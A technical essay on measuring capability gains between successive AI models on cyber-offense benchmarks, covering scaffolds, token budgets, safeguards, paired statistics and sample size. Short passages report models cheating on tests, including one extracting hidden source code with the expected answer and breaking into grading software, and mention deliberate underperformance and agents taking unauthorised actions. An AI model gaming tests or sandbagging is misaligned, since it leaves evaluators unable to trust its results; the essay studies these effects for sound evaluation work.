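| Scaffold | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 22.3% | 19.0% | −3.3 |
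| Cursor for both | 24.0% | 29% | +5 |

These results measure secure programming rather than attack, and each combination had one attempt per task. Cursor also served a mixture of Fable 5 variants with and without extended reasoning during the test. The size of the scaffold effect is therefore uncertain, but it is large enough that a gain of a few points is not good evidence of a better model if the scaffold changed too. Irregular similarly attributes progress on its own hard tasks partly to better scaffolds and tools. The best models went from near zero to about 60% on those tasks in the second half of 2025.

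An evaluator can reasonably use the same scaffold for both models or find the best scaffold for each, but the two designs measure different things.

Running both models in an identical scaffold isolates the effect of replacing the old model with the new one. The comparison can still favour one model, because a scaffold developed around the predecessor may suit the predecessor better. For example, the new model might have learned to work with tools that the old scaffold lacks, in which case the measured gain would be too small.

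Testing each model with its best scaffold shows how much more a determined attacker could do after the release, since such an attacker would look for the software that works best with each model. Irregular took this approach in its first FrontierCyber results for GPT-5.6 Sol, reporting the success rate of the strongest scaffold. But evaluators tend to put more work into the new model, and any improvement from that work then counts as a gain in capability.

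Trying more scaffolds raises the top score even if none is better than the others. Suppose every scaffold gives a 50% chance of success and the evaluator makes 40 attempts with each. The best of three scaffolds will score about 57% on average, through luck alone. If the evaluator tries three scaffolds with the new model and one with the predecessor, the new model will appear about seven points better. To prevent this, the evaluator should try the same scaffolds with both models, choose the best for each model on practice tasks, and score that scaffold with fresh attempts.

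The identical scaffold is the better main design for measuring a small difference because it has fewer ways to create a false gain. Release decisions also need the second design because they depend on what attackers could achieve. If the two designs produce different results, the report should include both.

### How the token budget sets the size of the difference

Giving both models the same token budget makes the comparison fair, but the measured difference still depends on which budget the evaluator chooses.

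AISI and Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 on parts of their private task sets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or passes through the scaffold's loop. Both let the models condense their earlier work so that they could continue after filling their working memory. Larger budgets helped all the models, but helped newer ones more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI cautions that it could not precisely separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model, and that the samples were too small to give exact success rates.

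A later, larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models on 71 of AISI's CTFs, with five attempts per task and a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models' success rates were still rising at the limit. The study divides progress between generations into reach (how many tasks a model can solve in at least two of five attempts), reliability (how consistently it solves them) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). On the CTFs, newer models improved in all three, and reach improved most on the harder tasks.

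With a small budget, the new model runs out of tokens before it can finish the hard tasks that only it could solve, so the test misses its gain in reach. A large budget hides a gain in efficiency, because the slower predecessor also has time to finish. The invented numbers below show both effects.

| Tokens per attempt | Hard tasks: predecessor | Hard tasks: new model | Difference | Easier tasks: predecessor | Easier tasks: new model | Difference |
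|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 5% | 5% | 0 | 40% | 70% | +30 |
| 10 million | 8% | 15% | +7 | 75% | 88% | +13 |
| 50 million | 10% | 30% | +20 | 90% | 92% | +2 |

An evaluator who ran only the hard tasks at 2.5 million tokens would report no gain, and one who ran only the easier tasks at 50 million would report almost none. A suite with equal numbers of both would show gains of 15, 10 and 11 points across the three budgets. The total would look fairly stable, even though the gain came entirely from the easier tasks at 2.5 million tokens and almost entirely from the hard tasks at 50 million.

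The same effect can distort estimates of the pace of progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the trend in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so an average gain at any token budget is likely to include losses on some tasks.

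It is unclear how general this pattern is. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but it finds no consistent trend in how much models gain per token. This would mean that newer models keep making progress for longer, though not necessarily faster. Either way, a small budget would remove much of the newer model's advantage on long tasks.

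McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations over a wide range of budgets, giving both models the same budget at each point. This doesn't require extra runs if the evaluator records how many tokens each success took and the model does not pace itself according to a limit it has been given. The evaluator can then use a run with a limit of 50 million tokens to work out what the model would have achieved with 10 million. AISI's results for The Last Ones include older models that had only 10 million tokens, so a reader can compare these fairly with Mythos Preview at 10 million but not at 100 million.

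Two models given the same number of tokens can cost different amounts to run. Irregular estimated that a successful attack cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. If Astra's tokens had cost three times as much, the saving would have disappeared. Attackers have to pay for the tokens they use, so the report should give the cost per successful attack alongside the score.

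Time limits and effort settings restrict computation less directly. For ExploitGym, OpenAI used limits of two and six hours in July and a token limit with no time limit in September. A time limit penalises a model for running on slower or busier servers. Reasoning effort settings, such as "high", control how much a model thinks before it acts, but the same setting can mean different amounts of thinking in two models, so OpenAI plots scores against tokens used at several effort levels.

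The evaluator should also give both models the same feedback during an attempt, because a test is easier when a model can guess repeatedly and is told whether each guess is right than when it must give a single answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt in their main experiment, which did not include hacking tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they were not.

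### Safeguards and refusals

Safeguards can change which of two models scores higher. OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra completed requests for security work, both with default access and with Daybreak Blue, its access programme for approved defenders.

| Type of work | Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a demonstration exploit | Default | 5% | 2.4% | −2.6 |
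| Writing a demonstration exploit | Daybreak Blue | 90% | 92% | +2 |
| Simulated attacks for security testing | Default | 8% | 7.4% | −0.6 |
| Simulated attacks for security testing | Daybreak Blue | 66% | 76.9% | +10.9 |

With default access, the newer model appears slightly weaker at both kinds of work. Slightly stricter safeguards are the likely reason, since it does better than its predecessor once the restrictions are relaxed.

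Safeguards can lower scores even on tests unrelated to hacking. As with version 5, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with the public safeguards added. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Anthropic attributes the gap to its cyber safeguards, which intervened on some tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for part of the gap.

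Fable 5, the previous public version, scored 42.0%, so the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is 13.8 points. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5.1 would give 18.9 points, but this would overstate the model's improvement by including the effect of removing the safeguards.

Most tests in this field run without production safeguards, including the main experiments in *ExploitGym* and OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on that benchmark. But removing the filters around a model does not remove the refusals it learned in training. Avoiding those refusals requires a "helpful-only" version from the developer, trained to comply with requests that the released model would refuse. Helpful-only versions can also differ from the released model in other ways. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. A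 comparison should therefore use the same kind of version for both generations.

If a model still refuses some questions, the evaluator has to decide how to count the refusals, and that choice can change the score considerably. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on a set of 60 questions about laboratory work, and 90.0% when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. This means it gave 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and six wrong answers. Excluding the refusals and evasive answers would make the score 38 of 44, or 86%.

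OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper limit on one model's ability. In a comparison, however, this rule favours whichever model refuses more, and GPT-6 Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests. The evaluator can bound the difference by calculating it twice. Counting the new model's refusals as successes and its predecessor's as failures gives the largest possible gain, and the reverse gives the smallest. If these bounds are far apart, the evaluator needs versions of the models that refuse less.

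Deliberate underperformance also distorts the difference if one model does it more than the other.

### Crashes, missing tasks and cheating

Servers fail and devices become unavailable during long tests. In Irregular's first FrontierCyber round, GPT-5.5 took 205 challenges and solved 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 197 and solved 19. The models took different numbers of challenges because some devices were not available for both. If the 197 challenges were all among the 205, the missing challenges cannot explain the gain, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least eight more of the shared challenges than GPT-5.5, a difference of at least four percentage points.

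Dropping a task for both models keeps the comparison fair but narrows what the test covers. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench because it had trouble setting up the rest. When a run crashes, the evaluator should repeat it whether or not the model seemed to be succeeding. Repeating only the crashed runs in which the model seemed to be failing gives it extra chances, and the model with more crashes benefits more.

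Cheating is harder to handle because the result can depend almost entirely on the rule for scoring it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the length, in hours of human work, of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

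| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. A predecessor that cheated less would have a narrower range of estimates, so the new model could look slightly or vastly better depending on the rule for scoring cheating. Counting cheating as failure may also understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut.

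Cheating is harder to deal with in hacking tests, because finding an unintended way into a system is the skill they are supposed to measure. A model that steals the flag by breaking into the grading software has cheated on the task, but it has also shown real offensive ability. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run both models again on the affected tasks. The report should still describe the break-in as evidence of capability, even if it does not count towards the score. METR says the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to give both models identical instructions.

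## Calculating the difference and its margin of error

Even when two models attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, part of the measured difference is due to chance. How large that part is depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

### Two sources of chance variation

One source of error is the choice of tasks. A suite of 100 hacking tasks is a selection from all the tasks its designers might have written, and a different selection would have produced a different score. The other source is variation between attempts, since a model that solves a task 60% of the time will sometimes fail it.

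Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as random draws from an unlimited pool of similar ones. With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of a model's average score is then

(variance of true success rates between tasks + average attempt variance ÷ K) ÷ n

where a task with true success rate p has attempt variance p(1 − p). The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

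Extra attempts at each task shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, making two attempts at each task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and making six cuts it by five-ninths. More attempts can never cut it by more than two-thirds, and only adding tasks reduces the rest.

If the claim is only about the tasks tested ("the new model does better on these 22 challenges"), the margin of error needs to include only the variation between attempts. A claim about similar tasks in general also has to account for the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen. Release decisions nearly always rest on the second kind of claim, because real attackers' targets are outside the benchmark.

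The two margins can be very different. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both for seven models that attempted each of 100 programming tasks five times. The margin from the attempts alone was 0.4 to 1.9 points, depending on the model, while the margin for tasks like these was 3.3 to 5.5 points. Even the wider margin is probably too narrow, because designers choose tasks rather than drawing them at random from a pool, and the formula cannot account for choices that happen to suit one model.

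### The paired difference

When both models have taken the same tasks, the evaluator should subtract task by task and then average. Let dᵢ be the new model's success rate on task i minus its predecessor's, and let D be the average of these differences over n tasks. The standard error of D is

√( Σ(dᵢ − D)² ÷ (n(n − 1)) )

The formula works whether the models get one attempt per task or several. The evaluator does not need a separate term for chance variation between attempts, because that variation already adds to the spread of the dᵢ.

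In the earlier invented example of tasks A to E, with five attempts at each, the differences were 0, −40, −60, +60 and +40 points, so their mean, D, is zero and its standard error is 22.8 points. For a claim about tasks like these, the margin of error is about 63 points, using a multiplier of 2.78 because there are only five tasks. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give about 45. For a claim about these five tasks alone, only the random variation between attempts matters, and the margin is about 19 points. An evaluator who treated each model's 25 attempts as 25 separate tasks would get 28 points, which is too large for a claim about these five tasks and too small for a claim about tasks like them.

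Pairing reduces the margin of error because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models. The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If the two models' scores vary equally from task to task and have a correlation of r, pairing removes a fraction r of the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives a half.) Pairing only requires keeping each model's results for each task.

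With a single attempt per task, each dᵢ can only be +1, 0 or −1. If b is the number of tasks that only the new model solves and c is the number that only the predecessor solves, then D = (b − c) ÷ n, and for a large suite the standard error is close to

√( ((b + c) ÷ n − D²) ÷ n )

The margin of error therefore depends mainly on the share of discordant tasks, (b + c) ÷ n.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show a tie

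Reports often give each model its own confidence interval, and readers tend to conclude that two models are equally capable if the intervals overlap. The results of Vrdoljak and colleagues show how this conclusion can be wrong.

| Models | Do their separate intervals overlap? | Difference (points) | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 3.6 | −1.4 to 9.7 |
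| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 17.2 | 11.8 to 22.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 6.5 | 1.6 to 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max | Yes | 6.5 | 3.0 to 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 1.0 | −2.2 to 3.5 |

The score intervals for Fable 5.1 (42.8% to 50.2%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (35.7% to 44.3%) overlap, but Fable 5.1 is ahead because the interval for their paired difference excludes zero. The same is true of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max.

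Requiring that two scores' 95% confidence intervals not overlap can double the gap needed to show a difference. If both scores have standard error s, their intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 3.92s. The interval for the difference excludes zero at a gap of 2.77s if the two sets of results are uncorrelated, and at 1.96s if their correlation is 0.5.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for evaluating language models, recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. This rule is cautious for ranking products but risky for checking whether a model has become more dangerous, because it makes real gains look like ties.

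Even after pairing, the comparison does not show whether Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra is better. Their scores on individual tasks have a correlation of only 0.42 and differ by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks. Pairing narrowed the margin of error only from about 7.2 to 5.5 points. The result does not show that the two models are equal either, since Opus 5.5 could be almost ten points better or slightly worse. A claim of equality needs an equivalence margin, which the evaluator has to set in advance.

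A margin of error also doesn't account for the effect of the evaluator's decisions. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and reran any run that hit the limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times to Opus 5.5 and apparently never to GPT-6 Astra. If they had kept those 27 runs and scored them as zero, Opus 5.5's lead would have shrunk from 3.6 points to about 0.2.

### A two-point gap on CyberGym

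Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65 on *CyberGym* and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, with one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, according to a third party's summary of the Mythos Preview system card. Neither model is the other's predecessor, but the gap between their scores is small enough to make a good test case.

A reader who has only the two scores must treat them as unpaired. The standard error of the difference is then

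√( (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 1,507 ) = 0.0173

and the margin is 1.96 times that, or 3.4 points. The interval runs from −1.4 to 5.4, so the reader cannot tell which model is better.

The paired interval could be much narrower. A gap of two points means Opus 4.6 solved about 30 more tasks than Sonnet 4.6, but many combinations of b and c have a difference of 30.

| Discordant tasks | Only Opus 4.6 solves | Only Sonnet 4.6 solves | 95% interval (points) | McNemar's exact test |
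|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 60 | 0.4 to 3.6 | p = 0.02 |
| 25% | 203 | 173 | −0.5 to 4.5 | p = 0.13 |
| 45% | 353 | 323 | −1.4 to 5.4 | p = 0.26 |

The last row is what we would expect if the two models' successes were independent, and it gives the same interval as the unpaired formula. Using that formula therefore amounts to assuming that 45% of the tasks are discordant.

McNemar's test, in the last column, uses only the discordant tasks. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to have been solved by either model, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. With only five discordant tasks, the difference can't be significant, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06.

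Opus 4.6 is therefore ahead if fewer than about 16% of the tasks are discordant. Otherwise, it is unclear which model is ahead. Reports rarely publish this share, but *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) does. It had models write 849 formal proofs that pieces of software were correct, with one attempt at each. Sonnet 4.5 solved ten tasks that Opus 4.5 did not, and Opus 4.5 solved 120 that Sonnet 4.5 did not, so 15% were discordant. For other pairs of neighbouring models, the share was between 18% and 39%.

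However, those models were at least 13 points apart, and a 13-point gap makes at least 13% of tasks discordant. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 with two different scaffolds each, and these two comparisons are better guides to the CyberGym case. Each model's scores differed by about six points between scaffolds, and 26% of tasks were discordant for GPT-5 and 19% for Sonnet 4.

Results also vary between runs of the same model. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 100 of the proof tasks three times. It solved 41, 39 and 39 of them, and 56 in at least one run. These totals imply that the results of two runs differed, on average, on between 17 and 33 of the 100 tasks. Stronger models may be more consistent. When Sonnet 4.5 had a second try at three groups of proofs, it solved only about 10% of those it had failed. At that rate, a model that scored 65% on a suite would get different results in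 two runs on roughly 7% of the tasks.

So both 10% and 25% are plausible for CyberGym, and the published scores do not establish that Opus 4.6 is better. Because the scores are rounded, 0.65 and 0.67 could be anywhere from one to three points apart. An unrounded gap of one point would be significant only if fewer than about 4% of tasks were discordant, while a gap of three points would be significant with up to 35% discordant. A developer could show whether the difference is significant by publishing b and c.

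Total scores are sometimes enough to show that a difference exceeds its margin of error. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, 16 points above Opus 4.6, and that lead is far outside any possible margin. Totals can also be enough on a small suite if the gap is large. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol broke one of 22 targets and GPT-6 Astra broke ten. If Astra's ten included the one Sol broke, then Astra alone broke nine targets and Sol alone broke none, which gives p = 0.004. If not, Astra alone broke ten and Sol alone broke one, which gives p = 0.01.

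McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no result for each task. For success rates over several attempts, or for partial credit, the evaluator can use a sign-flip permutation test instead. If the models were interchangeable, the sign of each dᵢ would be arbitrary, so the evaluator flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Vrdoljak and colleagues used 20,000 rounds of flips and found p = 0.20 for Opus 5.5 against GPT-6 Astra.

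### Tasks that share a target or a template

The CyberGym intervals above are calculated as if the tasks were independent, which they probably are not. About eight tasks come from each software project. If the new model is especially good with one project's code, it may gain on all eight tasks at once, so they provide less information than eight tasks from different projects.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. The evaluator adds up the deviations dᵢ − D within each project, squares each total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. When deviations within a project tend to have the same sign, they add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one, while on RACE-H, another reading test, it was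 only 10% larger.

The effect of clustering depends on what the tasks have in common. For clusters of m tasks each, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated ρ at 0.74 for maths problems generated from the same template in one benchmark, and at about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository in another. The standard deviation of the maths score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

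CyberGym's projects are more like repositories than templates. If ρ is 0.04 and 10% of tasks are discordant, the interval for the two-point gap widens from 0.4–3.6 to about 0.2–3.8, and Opus 4.6 stays ahead. But a ρ of just over 0.08 would bring zero into the interval. Qiu's figures are only a rough guide to ρ here, because they are for the scores of single models, while this calculation needs the correlation between *differences* in scores within a project.

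The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. The evaluator draws n tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats and keeping both models' results for each task together, and calculates D. After the evaluator repeats this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the values of D form the interval. If tasks come in clusters, the evaluator draws whole clusters. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many tasks, since the formulas give the same answer, but it is useful for more complicated scores and sampling schemes.

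*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI agents that exceed their instructions, uses a bootstrap of this kind. Its 201 office tasks come from only 47 templates, so the researchers resampled templates and used the same draw for both models in each comparison. DeepSeek V3.2 took unauthorised actions 16.4 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4, with an interval of 8.9 to 24.8. Each model had only one run per task. The intervals still include variation between runs, because luck in single runs adds to the spread of results across templates, so the researchers are too pessimistic when they write that their intervals do not capture it. But with one run per task, nobody can work out how much of the spread is luck.

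The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few clusters. In Qiu's tests, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. A cyber suite built around two or three simulated networks would have the same problem, however many tasks each network contains. Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from earlier results on more clusters and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for average success rates, but it fell as low as 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

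### Small suites and scores near 0% or 100%

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows this curve. The theorem doesn't guarantee a good approximation for only 20 results, which is about the size of many cyber suites.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates. Nominal 95% intervals based on the normal curve contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 tasks, and less often with smaller suites. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time, because resampling 20 results, for example, cannot produce outcomes absent from those 20.

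The normal formula fails most obviously when a model solves all of the tasks or none of them. According to *Section 3*, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran. The estimated variance p(1 − p) is then zero, so the formula puts each model's success rate at 100% and the difference between them at zero, with no margin of error for any of these figures. But a model with a true success rate of 95% would solve all 35 tasks about one time in six.

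For a single model's score, the Wilson interval is an easy fix. It contains every true success rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the variance at each candidate rate instead of the variance at the observed score. For 35 successes out of 35, it runs from 90% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it over the older Clopper–Pearson interval, which is safe but wider than necessary.

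Small suites can also produce false gains. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks, like OpenAI's set of recent browser flaws, and the new model solves every task its predecessor solved plus four more. The difference is 20 percentage points, and the paired normal interval runs from 2 to 38, which looks like a clear improvement. But McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.125, so two equal models whose results differed on four tasks would produce a split this lopsided one time in eight. The exact test is more reliable here because it counts the possible outcomes instead of approximating them.

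Miller recommends the central limit theorem for evaluations with a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works with thousands, but they would still abandon it everywhere because nobody can say in advance how many tasks are enough, and the alternatives are as easy to use and do no worse on large suites. The choice makes almost no difference for CyberGym, but it could change the conclusion for Irregular's 22 Atomic tasks or the 35 Cybench challenges.

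### What Bayesian and hierarchical models do instead

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. This gives a probability distribution over the possible rates, and the range containing the middle 95% of it is called a 95% credible interval. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible and the model solves S of N tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), which any statistics package can calculate. To compare two models, the evaluator can repeatedly draw a rate for each from its updated distribution and count how often the new model's rate is higher, or higher by more than, say, three points. The share of such draws estimates the probability that the new model is better, or better by that margin. A confidence interval does not give this probability, although people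 often read it as if it did.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every suite size. For paired comparisons on small suites, all the other methods they tried had coverage that was much too low. The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian intervals, because the simulated success rates came from the same distribution that the prior described. When the prior didn't match that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as intervals based on the normal approximation.

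*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents evalstats, a software package for small evaluations, still uses conventional rather than Bayesian methods, although it acknowledges that one of its own recommended intervals is evidence for the Bayesian side. It argues that reporting no uncertainty at all is far more dangerous than using either approach.

A prior that favours small differences is easy to defend because successive models are usually similar. It narrows the interval, but it also pulls the estimated gain towards zero, which suits a developer who hopes to show that nothing has changed. An evaluator who uses such a prior should also publish the result obtained with a neutral prior.

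Hierarchical models, also called multilevel models, deal with data that come in layers, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within skill areas. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out AISI's approach. In a typical version, the number of successes at a task follows a binomial distribution, and the log of the odds of success is the sum of separate effects for the AI model, the skill area, the task, and perhaps the pairing of AI model and skill area. The analysis estimates all the effects together. The accompanying software, also called *HiBayES*, works on logs from Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations.

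The main benefit is partial pooling, which means that the estimate for each area borrows from the others, and borrows more when the area has little data of its own. In simplified form, the pooled estimate for one area is

overall gain + w × (area's own gain − overall gain), with w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the area's own gain and τ is the standard deviation of true gains between areas. Suppose that the overall gain is 8 points, τ is 10, and five tasks on escaping from sandboxes show a gain of 30 with a standard error of 20. Then w is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 12.4 points. If 80 tasks had shown the same gain, the standard error would be about 5, w would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 25.6.

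Luettgau and colleagues present pooling as a way to get stable estimates from fewer than 20 data points, and it does reduce error on average. It is less suitable for detecting a sudden jump in one dangerous skill. If the new model has learned to escape from sandboxes but has improved at nothing else, pooling will shrink the estimate of that gain, especially if few tasks test it. Reports should therefore give the unpooled estimate alongside the pooled one.

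Luettgau and colleagues also criticise conventional tests for averaging the attempts at each task before the analysis, which they say discards information and makes conclusions overconfident. This criticism is fair when some tasks have many more attempts than others, or when the evaluator wants to know where the variation comes from. It does not apply to the overall difference in a balanced comparison, where both models attempt the same tasks the same number of times. In that case, the differences between the models' task averages already include the random variation between attempts, and Miller's paired formula is sound if the suite is large enough. Luettgau and colleagues' rule for interpreting the results is weaker than their model. They infer a difference when two intervals do not overlap, which has the drawback described above. They infer equivalence when the intervals overlap fully,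 but a small and noisy suite can produce full overlap for two very different models.

### Many models and many suites

At the usual 5% level, a comparison of two equally capable models will show a significant difference one time in 20. An evaluator who runs ten independent suites has a 40% chance of at least one false difference (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 22% chance of at least one false gain. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of models; nine models make 36 pairs.

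Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. With m comparisons, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 ÷ m, the second with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the results that the evaluator declares significant. It suits a broad search for areas to examine more closely, where a few false positives do little harm.

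Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. These gaps, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, would each have been significant if tested alone, with p-values of roughly 0.02 or 0.03. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the results for individual questions were not public. A paired test might have found some of these gaps significant even after the correction.

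A comparison of one new model with one predecessor usually needs less correction than a leaderboard. An evaluator who names a single main result before testing can judge it at the ordinary 5% level and adjust only the results from the other suites. The adjustment hides some real gains. With ten suites, a gain on only one of them must reach p = 0.005 to count as significant under Holm's method. A developer could therefore make a real improvement in exploit-writing lose its significance by adding suites on which no change is likely. Publishing the uncorrected interval for every suite alongside the corrected results makes this easy to spot.

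Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction because it estimates everything at once. Partial pooling pulls the extreme results that luck tends to produce toward the average, so it removes much of the problem among the suites in the model. But it does not protect against an evaluator who tries several versions of the hierarchical model or leaves out a suite after seeing its result.

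## How many tasks and attempts a small difference requires

A comparison may find no significant difference because the test was too small to detect one. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a true difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable difference, which an evaluator can estimate before running the test, is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with that power.

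### The smallest gain a suite can detect

At the two-sided 5% level, a test detects a difference when the measured value is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured value falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time, so the test detects a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors 80% of the time.

With one attempt at each of n tasks, the standard error of a small paired difference is about √(d ÷ n), where d is the share of discordant tasks. This gives two formulas:

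minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √(d ÷ n)

number of tasks needed = 7.85 × d ÷ (difference)²

If the two models get different results on 20% of tasks, detecting a gap of ten percentage points takes about 160 tasks. A five-point gap takes about 630 and a two-point gap about 3,900, because halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks needed. No cyber suite described so far is large enough to detect a two-point gap reliably at that rate of disagreement.

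| Suite | Tasks | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | 20 |
| FrontierCyber, September snapshot | 226 | 8 |
| ExploitGym, updated version | 869 | 4 |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 3 |

If 20% of tasks are discordant, a 20-point gain is the largest possible on Cybench. The two models get different results on only eight of the 40 tasks, and the new model would have to solve all eight. For a 22-task suite such as Irregular's Atomic, the formula requires a 27-point gain, which is impossible if only 20% of tasks are discordant. With one attempt per task, the suite therefore could not reach 80% power for any difference.

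Small suites also exaggerate the gains they detect. With 40 tasks, 20% of them discordant, a measured gain has to reach about 14 points to be significant. If the true gain is five points, the measured gain reaches that threshold about one time in ten, and it is then at least about 2.8 times the true gain.

The choice of test also affects how many tasks are needed. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version of McNemar's test has considerably less power than the ordinary version, so it needs more tasks. The mid-p version, a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split, needs hardly more tasks than the ordinary version. On a small suite, using mid-p instead of the exact test can change whether a result is significant. For example, a 5–0 split is not significant by the exact test but has a mid-p value of 0.03.

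On a suite with tasks clustered by project, as in CyberGym, a correlation of 0.04 within projects would raise the number of tasks needed to detect a two-point gap from 3,900 to about 5,000.

### Estimating the discordant share in advance

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question-answering methods, shows how much the discordant share can matter. With the same number of questions, a gain of 3.0 points between methods that seldom disagreed was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points between methods that disagreed more often.

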